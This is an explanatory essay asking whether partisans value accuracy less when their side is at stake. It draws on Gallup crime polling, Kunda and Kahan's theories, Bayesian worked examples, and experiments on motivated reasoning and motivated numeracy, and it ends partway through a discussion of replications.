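# Do people value accuracy less when their political side is at stake? Motivated reasoning and commitment to truth in polarised societies

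## What it means to value accuracy, and why party loyalty might compete with it

Supporters of rival political parties disagree about facts as well as policies. They give pollsters different answers about whether crime is rising or whether humans are warming the climate. The best-known explanation is motivated reasoning, in which people seek, judge or use evidence in ways that favour the conclusion they want. If that explanation is right, partisans care less about the truth when it would hurt their side. But following different news or answering carelessly could produce much the same disagreements, and researchers still argue over how to tell these causes apart.

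Crime is a useful example because official statistics provide something close to a right answer. The polling company Gallup regularly asks Americans whether there is more crime in the country than a year ago. In October 2024, under a Democratic president, 90% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats said yes, according to Gallup's *Smaller Majorities Say Crime In U.S. Is Serious, Increasing* (2024). The gap was the widest since the series began in 1989. After a Republican took office three months later, Gallup's *Crime in U.S. Seen as Less Serious for Second Straight Year* (2025) recorded a 36-point drop among Republicans, while the share of Democrats saying yes rose, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. The crime analyst Jeff Asher (2026) gives the newest figures in *Americans’ Perceptions Of Crime Are Starting to Reflect Reality*.

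| Gallup poll | President's party | Republicans who said crime was up | Democrats who said crime was up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Democratic | 90% | 29% |
| 2025 | Republican | 54% | 46% |
| 2026 | Republican | 35% | 45% |

Crime was falling the whole time. Violent crime fell 4.5% in 2024 and property crime 8%, according to AP's *Violent crime in the US dropped 4.5% last year, FBI data shows* (2025). The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) reports falls of 9.3% and 12.4% for 2025. So after 2024 Republicans' answers became more accurate, while Democrats' became less accurate just as the decline sped up. The change of president is unlikely to have made Republicans value accuracy more and Democrats value it less. A correct answer is weak evidence that someone cares about being correct, because party loyalty also leads people to correct answers when the facts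 suit their side.

Such a gap could also open because partisans have different information, or trust different parts of it. In October 2024, the latest FBI figures showed a fall in crime for 2023, while those from the Bureau of Justice Statistics showed no change. Gallup noted that Republicans in particular rated the FBI poorly, which would have given them a reason to discount its figures. The word "crime" is also vague, and Asher points out that one respondent may have murder in mind and another car break-ins. When the parties stood 34 points apart in 2022, Gallup suggested that people may notice crime news more when the other party governs, or may assume that things are bad. Some respondents may know better but give the answer that flatters their side. Others may want crime to be up because that would count against a president they dislike, and only this last group has let a wish shape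 its beliefs about crime.

### Accuracy goals and directional goals

The terms for describing that possibility come from the psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). An accuracy goal is the wish to reach the true conclusion, whatever it is, while a directional goal is the wish to reach a particular one. Kunda argued that both work by influencing which memories and rules of inference people use. People with an accuracy goal use the ones they think most appropriate, while people with a directional goal use the ones most likely to yield the conclusion they want.

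Experimenters create an accuracy goal in the laboratory by giving participants more reason to avoid a wrong judgement, without making any one conclusion more attractive. They might tell participants to expect to justify their judgements to other people. In the studies that Kunda reviewed, such participants relied less on ethnic stereotypes when they marked essays, and the order of the evidence influenced them less in a simulated murder trial. The instruction worked only when it came before the evidence, so the goal seems to change how people take in information, not just how cautiously they word their judgements.

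But wanting to be right is not enough, because people also need a better method and must recognise it as better. In one experiment, participants who expected to justify their predictions thought harder but also gave more weight to irrelevant details. In another, telling people to be objective about research that contradicted their views did not reduce their bias, but asking how they would have judged the same study with the opposite results eliminated it. Those participants apparently lacked a technique more than a motive, so a biased answer may not show indifference to truth.

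People with directional goals still cannot believe whatever they like. In Kunda's account, they try to build a case for the conclusion they want that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they accept the conclusion only if they succeed. For example, a student who wants to expect academic success recalls past successes more readily than failures, and feels that the record supports the forecast. Kunda called this an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase taken from earlier work. The student does not notice that they searched only part of their memory, or that they would have recalled different memories if they had wanted a different conclusion.

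The account suggests why it was so easy to disagree about crime in October 2024. Without lying, a Democrat could point to the FBI's figures and a Republican could doubt them because the other agency's figures were flat, then support the rest of the case with a few memorable news reports. The Republican's case would have been much harder to make if every agency had reported that crime had halved.

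Kunda raised the possibility that wanting something to be true may do little more than lead a person to ask whether it is true. The person would then look for instances that fit, as people tend to do with any hypothesis. Participants asked whether they were extraverted recalled more extraverted behaviour than those asked whether they were introverted, even though no wish to be either was involved. Kunda thought the overall case for directional reasoning, or reasoning towards a desired conclusion, was strong, but conceded that the evidence for this biased memory search was limited and partly indirect.

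Researchers also disagree about how the two goals relate, which affects what "valuing accuracy less" could mean. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) treats them as separate, so someone can badly want both the truth and a particular answer. Other researchers place them at opposite ends of one scale, so that a stronger desire for one means a weaker desire for the other. If the goals are separate, a partisan who gets the facts wrong may want the truth as much as ever but want a particular answer more.

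### What an error costs, and what disloyalty costs

The legal scholar Dan Kahan (2016) argues in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* that when people want a particular answer about crime statistics, the wish comes from belonging to a group. Holding some factual beliefs shows which side a person is on. Identity-protective cognition is motivated reasoning whose goal is to keep one's standing in a group that shares such a belief. A person can reason this way without caring much about party politics, as long as the people they depend on hold the belief.

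Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2*, adds that a mistaken belief about climate change does an ordinary person no harm, because one voter or consumer has too little influence to alter the climate or climate policy. In Earth Day remarks on the Cultural Cognition Project website, Kahan said that what an ordinary individual believes about climate change "has no impact on the climate". But someone who takes the wrong side can lose the goodwill of people whose support they need. It is therefore rational for each individual to handle evidence in whatever way keeps them in good standing with those people. When everyone does so, the country fails to agree on facts that it needs, and everyone is worse off.

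It is hard to dispute that people can be wrong about politics without suffering for it. But that alone would predict ignorance and guesswork, with guesses erring in both directions. For errors to consistently favour a person's party, that person must face a real penalty for disagreeing with it. The penalty must vary a great deal, since someone whose friends never discuss crime statistics risks very little by knowing them.

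Another difficulty is that people could privately believe the truth and repeat the party line in company, since their friends cannot see what they believe. Kahan answers that sincere belief reliably disposes a person to act in ways that signal membership. Pretence presumably does so less reliably. This is plausible, but the argument concerns what would be useful to people and doesn't show how often they form beliefs this way.

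### A choice between being right and being loyal

A small model makes the cost argument easier to inspect. Suppose a voter's party makes a factual claim, and the evidence she has seen gives it a probability *p* of being true. Being right is worth *B* to her. Agreeing with her party is worth *L*. If she accepts the claim she can expect *pB* + *L*, and if she rejects it she can expect (1 − *p*)*B*. She does better by accepting it whenever

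*L* > (1 − 2*p*)*B*.

Now let the party's politicians promote two things: a medicine for an illness she has, and a tax cut that they say will pay for itself. On her evidence each claim has a 20% chance of being true, and agreeing with the party is worth 10 units in either case. Being right about the medicine is worth 1,000 units, since she is the one who will swallow it. A correct national decision about the tax is worth 1,000 units to her as well, but the chance that her opinion settles the matter is one in a million, so being right is worth 0.001. (All the numbers are invented.)

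| Claim | Value of being right | Expected value of accepting the claim | Expected value of rejecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The medicine works | 1,000 | 0.2 × 1,000 + 10 = 210 | 0.8 × 1,000 = 800 |
| The tax cut pays for itself | 0.001 | 0.2 × 0.001 + 10 = 10.0002 | 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0008 |

She rejects the claim about the medicine and accepts the one about the tax, although her intelligence, evidence and loyalty are the same in both cases. Loyalty would change her mind about the medicine only if it were worth more than 600 units. Kahan makes the same point by noting that democratic citizens are also parents and people trying to make money, and that being wrong in those roles would frustrate their goals.

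Now suppose the voter also values truth for its own sake, and call that value *T*. It adds to the truth's practical value, which is close to zero in the tax case. She now rejects the party's claim only if *T* is greater than about *L*/(1 − 2*p*). If *p* is 20% and loyalty is worth 10, *T* must exceed 16.7. If the evidence is more ambiguous and *p* is 40%, *T* must exceed 50. She therefore has to value truth more to reject the claim when the evidence is ambiguous, which fits Kunda's observation that people need some material to build a case from.

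*T* is the nearest thing in the model to commitment to truth, and it can stay fixed while behaviour changes. For a voter with *T* at 20 and *p* at 20%, the truth is worth 12 units more than the party line, which outweighs a loyalty reward of 10. If hostility between the parties grows and the loyalty reward rises to 15, she switches to the party's answer, although she values truth as much as before.

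Nobody does these sums. Kahan describes motivated reasoning as unconscious, and Kunda's subjects cannot simply choose what to believe. The model also leaves out effort. Kunda notes that people weigh the work of finding an answer against the benefit. When the benefit is 0.001, it makes sense even for someone with no party never to look up the evidence on tax.

### Priors, and the weight of evidence

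The voter's 20% had to come from somewhere. Before she saw any evidence she had a prior, meaning how probable she already thought the claim. Bayes's rule, a theorem of probability, gives the amount by which new evidence should change it. It is simplest in odds:

prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds.

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose she began at even odds, 1 to 1, and then read a study whose result was four times as likely if the tax cut does not pay for itself as if it does. The ratio is one quarter, so her new odds are 1 to 4, which is a 20% probability that the tax cut pays for itself. Changing a belief by this amount is called Bayesian updating.

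People can all update correctly and still disagree. In Kahan's hypothetical example, two people read the same study on climate change and both give it a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of a human cause. One raises their estimate of the probability of a human cause from 33% to 60%, and the other from 1% to 3%. Both have correctly tripled their odds, but the gap between their estimates has grown from 32 percentage points to 57.

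A directional goal distorts the likelihood ratio. Someone who dismisses a study because it helps the other party gives it a ratio of 1, so their odds don't change. Bayes's rule allows this because it doesn't specify how to arrive at the ratio. An accuracy goal requires basing the ratio only on the quality of the evidence. Kahan distinguishes identity-protective cognition from confirmation bias, in which people judge evidence by how well it fits what they already believe, whatever their group thinks. The two look alike in practice because years of party loyalty will have shaped a person's priors as well as their reaction to new evidence, which is one reason a motive is so hard to prove.

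### Beliefs, statements and standards

Commitment to truth can apply to what a person believes, what they say, and the standard to which they hold others. A Republican in 2024 might have believed that crime was falling, told Gallup that it was rising, and been furious at a Democratic politician who misquoted a crime figure. Another Republican might have sincerely believed that crime was rising and wanted every politician, including Republicans, to get the numbers right. The poll would have recorded the same answer from both. Kahan's argument about the social risk of dissent applies most directly to statements, since friends can hear them, and extends to beliefs only with the further step about sincerity. Standards are separate from beliefs, since a person may know that an ally's claim is false and decide that it does not matter.

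Researchers ask whether people really value accuracy less when their political side is at stake, or whether prior beliefs, inattention and insincere answers explain the pattern. They also ask whether any such drop differs between political groups. The crime polls cannot settle this second question. Republicans shifted by 36 points between 2024 and 2025 and Democrats by 17, but crime was falling, so the facts and the change of president pushed Republicans in the same direction, while the two influences conflicted for Democrats.

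It remains to ask whether the loss has grown and whether polarisation caused it to grow. Polarisation can mean distance between the parties' positions or hostility between their supporters. In the model, hostility would raise the value of loyalty, whereas a decline in commitment to truth would lower *T*. Either change could leave more people with false beliefs. The size of the partisan gap is a poor guide to which has happened, since the gap on crime went from a record 61 points to 8 in a single year.

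## Weighing evidence: telling bias from honest disagreement

The classic test for a directional goal is to hold the evidence fixed and change which side it helps. In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper had supporters and opponents of capital punishment rate research articles for and against it. Both groups gave higher ratings to the articles that agreed with them. In the tightest versions, experimenters write one study and change only its result, so people see the same methods with either a welcome or an unwelcome finding. Ditto and colleagues (2019) pooled 51 experiments that match information in this way.

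Charles Taber and Milton Lodge brought the idea into political science in 2006, with experiments on gun control and affirmative action. The political scientist Alexander Coppock describes the gun control version in a book draft, *Persuasion in Parallel* (2019). Students read four arguments for gun control and four against. They rated the arguments on their own side higher and spent longer reading the opposing ones. When they listed their thoughts, they put more effort into attacking arguments they disagreed with than into supporting those they agreed with. In a separate task, they could read material from the Republican Party, the National Rifle Association, the Democratic Party and a group called Citizens Against Handguns, and they tended to choose sources that shared their views.

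All this can look like a failure to care about the truth, since someone who wanted only the truth would presumably judge a study by its methods, whether or not the result was welcome.

### What an honest reader would do

An honest reader should consider a study's result when judging its quality, because a surprising result is evidence that the study may be flawed. When a bathroom scale shows nine kilos for an adult, it is sensible to conclude that the scale is broken.

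Suppose Anna and Ben want only the truth about whether the death penalty deters murder. Anna thinks there is an 80% chance that it does, and Ben thinks there is a 20% chance. They agree about everything else. Half of all studies are sound, and a sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time. The rest are no better than a coin toss. (The numbers are invented.) Both now read a study that finds a deterrent effect.

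Anna expects a sound study to find deterrence with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. For Ben the figure is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. Both expect a junk study to find it half the time. Bayes's rule then gives the probability that this particular study is sound:

Anna: 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.50) = 60%

Ben: 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.50) = 34%

If the study had found no deterrence, the two figures would swap. An experimenter would record a clear case of bias, even though neither person wants to reach either conclusion.

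Anna and Ben's opinion of the study is separate from the weight they should give it. If the death penalty deters murder, a study picked at random has a 70% chance of finding that it does. If it doesn't, the chance of that finding is 30%. If the study finds deterrence, Anna and Ben should therefore both multiply their odds that the death penalty deters murder by 7/3.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
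| Belief in deterrence before reading | 80% | 20% |
| Probability that the study is sound | 60% | 34% |
| Belief in deterrence after reading | 90% | 37% |

So Ben thinks the study is probably junk, but it still moves him 17 points towards its conclusion. He would make a mistake if he then treated his low opinion of the study as a further reason to discount it, because he would be counting his prior twice and would end up at about 30%. But the experimenter can't tell from the rating Ben gives whether he has done that.

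Coppock works through a more extreme case, in which climate sceptics think that only 5% of studies are good. They expect a good study to conclude that climate change is real 1% of the time, and a bad one 95% of the time. When a study does conclude that climate change is real, they should put the chance that it is good at about one in 1,800. For a study that calls climate change a hoax, the figure is 51%. They have reasoned correctly from starting beliefs that are badly wrong. Beliefs about which studies are good can also easily explain the other habits that Taber and Lodge recorded. People naturally spend more time criticising a study that they think is bad, and when reading takes effort they pick the sources that they expect to be right.

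Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, give more weight to trust. Someone who distrusts climate scientists will discount their report even if she wants only the truth, and so will someone who wants climate change to be false. Druckman and McGrath call this the "observational equivalence problem", because an observer sees the same behaviour from both.

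People can have sensible reasons even for moving away from the evidence. In one experiment, Republicans read one of eight messages in favour of government action on climate change. None of the messages raised their support, and three lowered it. A listener who thinks a speaker is well informed but has opposing interests can sensibly do the opposite of what the speaker advises, so this reaction isn't necessarily stubbornness.

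The sceptics disagree about exactly what honesty allows. Druckman and McGrath define an accuracy goal as one that leads a person to assess evidence independently of the belief it bears on, although the person may consider how much they trust the source. By that definition, Ben's low rating of the study would count against him. The rule seems right for how much weight he gives the study, but too strict for how he judges its quality.

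Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that two standard designs often fail for this kind of reason. One switches the outcome of a study, as above. The other attaches a party's endorsement to a policy and measures whether support for the policy changes. A Democrat who trusts Democratic politicians to recognise a good policy learns something from their endorsement, so we would expect that person to change their mind even without any political motive.

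None of this shows that partisans reason honestly. Druckman and McGrath conclude only that there is little clear evidence either way on climate change. They think it matters which account is right, because a messenger doubters find credible could persuade them if they have an accuracy goal. With doubters who have a directional goal, somebody would have to change what they want or find a way for them to get it while accepting the evidence.

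### A message with nothing to learn from

To tell bias from honest disagreement, researchers need a piece of evidence that should not change an honest reader's opinion, whatever she already believed. The economist Michael Thaler devised one for an experiment in *The Fake News Effect* (2020).

Participants first answered a factual question with a number. In one question, they read that the American murder and manslaughter rate was 54 per million in 2008, before Barack Obama took office, and had to estimate the rate in 2016 (it was 53). They had to give their median, the number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. A computer then randomly chose one of two sources: "True News", which always told the truth, or "Fake News", which always told the opposite. Participants read a message saying that the answer was greater or less than their guess, without learning which source sent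 it. They then judged how likely it was to have come from True News.

Suppose a Republican guesses 60, meaning she thinks the true rate is equally likely to be above or below 60, and then reads that the answer is greater than 60. True News sends that message if the true rate is above 60, and Fake News sends it if the true rate is below 60. She considers these equally likely, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the message should not change her opinion of the source. The same is true if the message is "less than 60", and for a Democrat who guesses 50.

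If everybody had read the same message, that the rate was greater than 54, a Republican who was 80% sure that murder had risen would think True News four times as likely as Fake News to send it. If she began with no view about the source, she would honestly put the chance that it came from True News at 80%. A Democrat who began the same way but thought a rise only 20% likely would put it at 20%, and the two would be in the same position as Anna and Ben. Thaler removes this difference by tying the message to each person's own guess.

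The experiment ran in June 2018 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. The main analysis covers 897 Americans who passed the attention checks and preferred one party, 627 of whom preferred the Democrats. They answered questions on nine political topics, including refugees, gun laws and racial discrimination, and more accurate answers raised their chance of a $10 bonus. On average, they thought a message was 9 percentage points more likely to be true when it suited their party. The gap appeared on eight of the nine topics and was larger among stronger partisans. Trust in messages on neutral subjects, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between, so people trusted messages that suited their party too much and messages that didn't too little. Thaler found the same pattern in a new sample a year later.

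Participants also trusted the false messages about politics 6 points more than the true ones, probably because partisans' wrong guesses tend to favour their party. If a Republican overestimated the murder rate, the true message says it was lower than she guessed, which she would rather not hear.

Participants may simply have been cheering for their side. To test this, Thaler let half of them guess the number again after the message. He reasoned that anyone who only wanted to make a partisan statement had already made it with the first guess and had no reason to go further. But people followed congenial messages more readily than uncongenial ones. The argument is good but not conclusive, because someone who enjoys siding with their party might do it twice.

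A more awkward possibility is that the first guess is not a real median, as the test requires. People may answer in a hurry, then think again when they see the message and lean further towards what they already believed, which would favour congenial messages even without motivated reasoning. Thaler found that participants spent almost as long on congenial messages as on uncongenial ones (14.6 and 14.8 seconds), which counts against this explanation, but he concedes that honest mistakes in the first guess are hard to rule out.

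The 9-point gap is probably the cleanest evidence that party preference can distort a judgement about evidence, but it is a much poorer measure of how far people value accuracy. In Thaler's model, the distortion is the strength of a person's wish multiplied by their susceptibility to it, and the experiment measures only the product. The payment rule also barely penalised the error, since a participant who should have answered 50% but answered 54.5% could expect to lose about 0.2 of the 100 points on offer. People who gave up that little for the comfort of trusting good news might behave quite differently if they stood to lose more.

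### The order of the evidence

Real news sources are neither perfectly honest nor perfectly dishonest, and they don't send messages about anyone's median. For *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (2025), Andrew Little and Salvatore Nunnari wanted a test that would work with ordinary political information. They based it on Bayes's rule, in which each piece of evidence multiplies the odds, so the order of the evidence doesn't change the result.

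Suppose a voter begins at even odds on whether a ballot measure is a good idea. Her party's endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 2, and an argument against the measure has a ratio of 1/4. Whichever she meets first, she ends at

1 × 2 × 1/4 = 1/2,

or odds of 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. Now suppose that loyalty affects how she reads. Once she knows that her party is in favour, she may wave the argument away and stay at 2 to 1, or 67%. If she had met the argument before the endorsement, she would have had no partisan reason to resist it. So an endorsement that does more when it comes first is a sign of motivated reasoning. The test also lets people trust their party as much as they like, which deals with Druckman and McGrath's objection.

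Little and Nunnari recruited 1,500 Democrats and Republicans through Prolific, a website for online studies. They chose six real ballot measures that had supporters and opponents in both parties, so they could truthfully present each measure as either a Democratic or a Republican cause. Some participants, for example, saw that two Democrats supported a 2024 Colorado proposal on ranked-choice voting and two Republicans opposed it. Everyone also read a short argument for or against the measure, either before or after the endorsements.

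The familiar patterns all appeared. Participants rated arguments that fitted their initial view about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale. They said they were about 12 points more likely to vote for a measure when their own party endorsed it than when the other party did, and about 5 points more likely when given an argument for it rather than one against. Anyone using the classic design would have reported strong partisan bias. But the endorsements had no greater effect when they came first (the estimated difference was −0.8 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero), and participants were no better at remembering arguments that suited their party.

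The arguments had little effect to begin with, which limits how much bias this result can rule out. When the argument came first, reading one in favour rather than one against made a difference of only about 4 points. If everyone who already knew their party's position had ignored every uncongenial argument, the order effect would have been about 2 points. The confidence interval ends at about 1 point, so the data rule out wholesale dismissal but are consistent with people discounting uncongenial arguments by up to about half. The test would also miss people who reinterpret an argument after learning where their party stands, and a motive that had already shaped someone's priors would not produce an order effect.

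Little and Nunnari then ran a second experiment with another 1,500 people, without showing anyone party information. Participants had to write an argument for or against each of three measures, with the side chosen at random, and could win a bonus if the researchers found it persuasive. Everyone read four pieces of information before writing, but some learned their side before reading and others afterwards.

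This time it mattered whether people learned their side before or after reading. Those who had to argue in favour ended up more likely to support the measure than those who had to argue against, by about 7 points among people who learned their side after reading and by nearly 12 points among people who knew from the start. In the group that knew from the start, the two sides' views had already begun to separate during the reading. Little and Nunnari estimate that this early separation accounts for about half of the extra effect, although they had not planned that analysis in advance. Differences in what people remembered were small and not statistically significant.

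Having a case to make therefore seems to bias people's reading more than knowing their party's position does, at least on obscure ballot measures. People who wrote arguments may still have cared about the truth as much as before, but they had gained another goal and paid more attention to information that served it. Little and Nunnari suspect, but have not tested, that politicians and activists, who spend their working lives arguing, may be more prone to motivated reasoning than the voters researchers usually study.

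### Teams without a history

Experiments with real parties are difficult because the parties' supporters start out knowing different things. *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation* (Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski, 2026) avoided this problem by inventing new groups. Americans took a fake personality test that supposedly matched them to Team Spain or Team Greece, but the assignment was random and some people got no team. They then judged whether statements were true or false. Some statements flattered Spain, such as the claim that it has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece, and others flattered Greece. Sources differ on the number of participants. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* gives over 600, while ScienceUpFirst's *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of misinformation* gives 1,400.

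The analysis used signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell true statements from false ones from their general readiness to accept a statement. Suppose, with invented figures, that members of Team Spain accept 70% of the true statements that flatter Spain and 40% of the false ones. For statements that flatter Greece, they accept 60% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. The gap is 30 points in both cases, so they distinguish truth from falsehood about equally well, but they need less convincing to accept statements that flatter Spain.

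Hubeny and colleagues found this kind of shift. People were more willing to accept statements that favoured their team and less willing to accept statements that favoured the other team. A random draw had assigned them to teams, so members of Team Spain could not have known more about Spain on average than members of Team Greece. Different knowledge therefore cannot explain the result.

In signal detection theory, the best threshold for accepting a claim depends on how bad each kind of error would be. If it bothers a person more to reject a true compliment to her team than to accept a false one, she should accept compliments on weaker evidence. She may still tell true from false as well as ever, and she may want to be right about most things. This fits the idea that group loyalty competes with accuracy. But some participants may have been playing along with an obvious game, and we can't infer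 from teams formed minutes earlier how much of the disagreement between Democrats and Republicans comes from motive.

The result is hard to reconcile with Little and Nunnari's first experiment, in which real party loyalties made no detectable difference to how people read an argument. One likely reason is that the subject matter differed. A claim about Nobel Prizes makes one group look better than the other, and the answers to most of Thaler's questions about crime or refugees help one party's case. Whether Colorado should adopt ranked-choice voting reflects well or badly on hardly anyone. Perhaps people protect their group's reputation more than the policies it endorses. Nobody has yet tested this directly by using both kinds of claim in the same experimental design.

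### When opposing groups move together

Coppock finds that partisans who are shown evidence against their views usually move towards it. If they rejected such evidence, it would have no effect or drive them further the other way. With Emily Ekins and David Kirby, he had Americans read a newspaper article by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat tax of 14.5%, while control groups read nothing. They ran the experiment on about 1,000 people from Mechanical Turk and on policy professionals such as journalists, lawyers and political staff in Washington. On a seven-point scale, Democrats and Republicans in the control groups stood more than a point apart on Mechanical Turk and about two and a half points apart among the professionals. In both samples, the article moved both parties towards the flat tax by between half a point and a full point.

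Coppock reports the same pattern across many experiments and calls it persuasion in parallel. The typical effect is about five percentage points, and a third to a half of it remains after ten days. None of his experiments showed information persuading one group while moving another in the opposite direction.

Lord, Ross and Lepper reported that mixed evidence drove the two sides further apart, and Taber and Lodge made a similar claim. Coppock thinks both were mistaken, partly because neither study assigned information at random. Taber and Lodge's students chose much of their own reading, and mostly chose sources that favoured their own side. If each student had moved towards whatever they read, the two sides would have moved apart without anyone resisting an argument. When Redlawsk and colleagues (2010) randomly varied the amount of unwelcome information, small amounts had little effect and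 larger amounts moved people towards the information.

Coppock thinks much of the confusion comes from treating dislike of evidence as rejection of it. A person can leave a family argument furious with an uncle but slightly more persuaded by what he said. Similarly, Ben says the study is probably junk but raises his estimate from 20% to 37%.

Parallel movement is strong evidence that partisans are not immune to argument, but it does not show that they have no directional goal. Suppose two people both start at 50% and then see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. One reads it fairly and moves to 80%. The other dislikes the conclusion, treats the ratio as 2, and moves to 67%. Both have moved in the direction of the evidence, so an experimenter who looked only at direction would miss the second person's bias. Even when partisans move equally, party loyalty may already have shaped their priors.

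Coppock accepts that an experimenter can choose what people read and record what they say afterwards, but cannot see what happens in between. He points out that Bayesian reasoning could produce any change of opinion if there are no limits on people's priors or on how they interpret evidence, and that some mixture of accuracy goals and directional goals could too. He therefore does not claim that his results show people are good Bayesians.

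Many persuasion experiments are also limited because they measure support for a policy, such as a flat tax, and no official statistic can show whether that support is correct. A Democrat who becomes more supportive of a flat tax after reading Senator Paul's argument has been open to argument, but she has not clearly become more accurate. Her views would also move in parallel with everyone else's if she simply believed everything she read.

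### A reply to the sceptics

Defenders of the theory of partisan motivated reasoning can reply, without relying on any single experiment, that an ingenious sceptic can find priors and patterns of trust to fit almost any result. They can argue that an explanation should also account for why partisan errors take the form they do.

On their account, people who identify with a party want to justify its claim to power, so they look for material that supports its case and believe much of what they find. This would explain why partisans' beliefs so consistently help their party, even when those beliefs are unpleasant, such as the belief that crime is rising. If this were ordinary wishful thinking, people in both parties would prefer to believe that their streets are safe.

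The same account would explain Coppock's results. A press secretary who denied everything would convince nobody, so a good one concedes what can't be denied and argues about what it means. Partisans seem to do this too. Gaines and colleagues (2007) found that during the Iraq war, Democrats and Republicans came to agree on how many Americans had died and that troops had found no weapons of mass destruction. But they disagreed about whether the number of deaths was high and why the weapons had not been found. Studies that measure only whether people accept a fact would miss this kind of bias.

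Defenders also ask why people who want only the truth would rely on plainly partisan news outlets when they are careful about whom they believe elsewhere. The sceptic's best answer is that partisans think their own side is better informed and better intentioned. If so, trusting it is reasonable, and the useful slant in their beliefs comes from the politicians and journalists who supply the information. That could explain much of what people believe about crime. It works less well for Team Spain, whose members had no trusted outlets and no history, and for Thaler's participants, who knew that a computer had picked the source at random.

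Little and Nunnari's experiment on arguing fits the press secretary account very well, since people who had a case to make read the evidence differently, but their experiment on endorsements fits badly. If party loyalty is enough to turn people into their party's advocates, telling them which side the party was on should have done so, and there was no sign that it did. A defender of the account could plausibly reply that ranked-choice voting in Colorado gives partisans very little to defend. But if the account allows partisans both to bend the evidence and to yield to it, its defenders need to specify in advance when to expect each.

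## Whether better reasoners are more biased

If partisans defend their side the way a press secretary does, the best reasoners should defend it most skilfully, and disagreement between the parties should be greatest among them. But if partisans disagree because they misread evidence, those who read it well should disagree less. This matters for schools because lessons in statistics would reduce misreading but would also give loyal partisans better tools for defending their side.

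Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested these predictions against each other. They measured numeracy, which covers both skill with numbers and the habit of thinking about them carefully. They believe they found that numerate people use their skill selectively, when it helps them reach a conclusion that suits their side, which they call motivated numeracy.

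### The skin cream and the handgun ban

Participants saw the results of an invented experiment. In one version, researchers gave a new skin cream to some patients with a rash but not to others, then counted how many in each group got better or worse.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

People who used the cream did worse than people who did not. Of the 298 who used it, 74.8% got better, compared with 83.6% of the 128 who did not. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that two tempting shortcuts would lead to the wrong answer, that the cream works. One is to notice that far more users got better than got worse (223 against 75). The other is to notice that more people got better with the cream than without it (223 against 107), which ignores the difference in group size.

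Other participants saw the same numbers in a study of cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns.

| | Crime fell | Crime rose |
|---|---|---|
| Banned concealed handguns | 223 | 75 |
| No ban | 107 | 21 |

Here the right answer is that crime was more likely to rise in cities with a ban, a conclusion that suits most conservatives. For some participants, the researchers swapped the column headings, so that the right answer for the same numbers was that crime was more likely to fall in cities with a ban. They did the same with the skin cream table. Each participant saw only one of the four versions.

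The polling company YouGov recruited 1,111 American adults for the experiment in spring 2013. Participants answered nine numeracy questions and got an average of 3.7 right. 59% of them misread the table. When the table was about skin cream, political outlook made no real difference to how well people read it, but numeracy made a large one. Three quarters of participants in the top 10% for numeracy found the right answer, compared with fewer than 50% of those in the top half.

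On handguns, politics and numeracy both mattered. Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to compare people who got three numeracy questions right with people who got seven right. Among the low scorers, partisans whose side the right answer suited were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than partisans whose side it hurt. Among the high scorers the gap was 45 points. It was wider because numeracy helped people mainly when the right answer was congenial:

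| What the table really showed | Gain from numeracy, liberal Democrats | Gain from numeracy, conservative Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Crime more likely to fall with a ban | 32 points | 3 points |
| Crime more likely to rise with a ban | 11 points | 21 points |

(The gains of 3 and 11 points were statistically indistinguishable from zero.)

Kahan and colleagues explain this by saying that partisans stop thinking once they reach an answer they like. A quick look at the table suggests the wrong answer. Partisans who like that answer accept it, however good they are with numbers. Those who dislike it look again, but they need some skill to find the mistake. On this account, the less numerate partisans were not simply choosing their party's answer. If they had been, they would have done as well as the numerate ones whenever that answer was correct. The numerate partisans were not being foolish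 either, if a wrong opinion about gun laws does an individual as little harm as Kahan argues.

This elegant explanation rests on an imprecise result. The gap was 20 points wider among high scorers than among low scorers, with a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 36 points.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Ballarini and Sloman reported in 2017 that they could not reproduce the effect, but this early failure was easy to dismiss because they had tested only 55 people. A guest post on Kahan's blog for the Cultural Cognition Project asked whether the study was a convincing replication. Kahan and Ellen Peters repeated the experiment with 1,596 participants and found the effect again. They argued that testing it required a large sample of typical Americans.

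Some early experiments by other researchers also found the effect. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, mention two. In one, 504 Australians read a table about climate change, and in the other, 1,347 people read tables on topics such as health care and same-sex marriage.

Connor and colleagues then tried it on 746 people, most of them British, with a table about whether stricter entry rules for immigrants reduced radicalisation. Participants read the table better when the result suited their outlook, but this bias was no greater among the more numerate. The test was weak, partly because the researchers could not afford the 1,600 participants they had planned for. Everyone also had to spend about ten minutes researching the topic online before seeing the table. Participants averaged 5.4 out of 7 on the numeracy questions,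 so the scores could barely separate people with good numeracy from those with very good numeracy.

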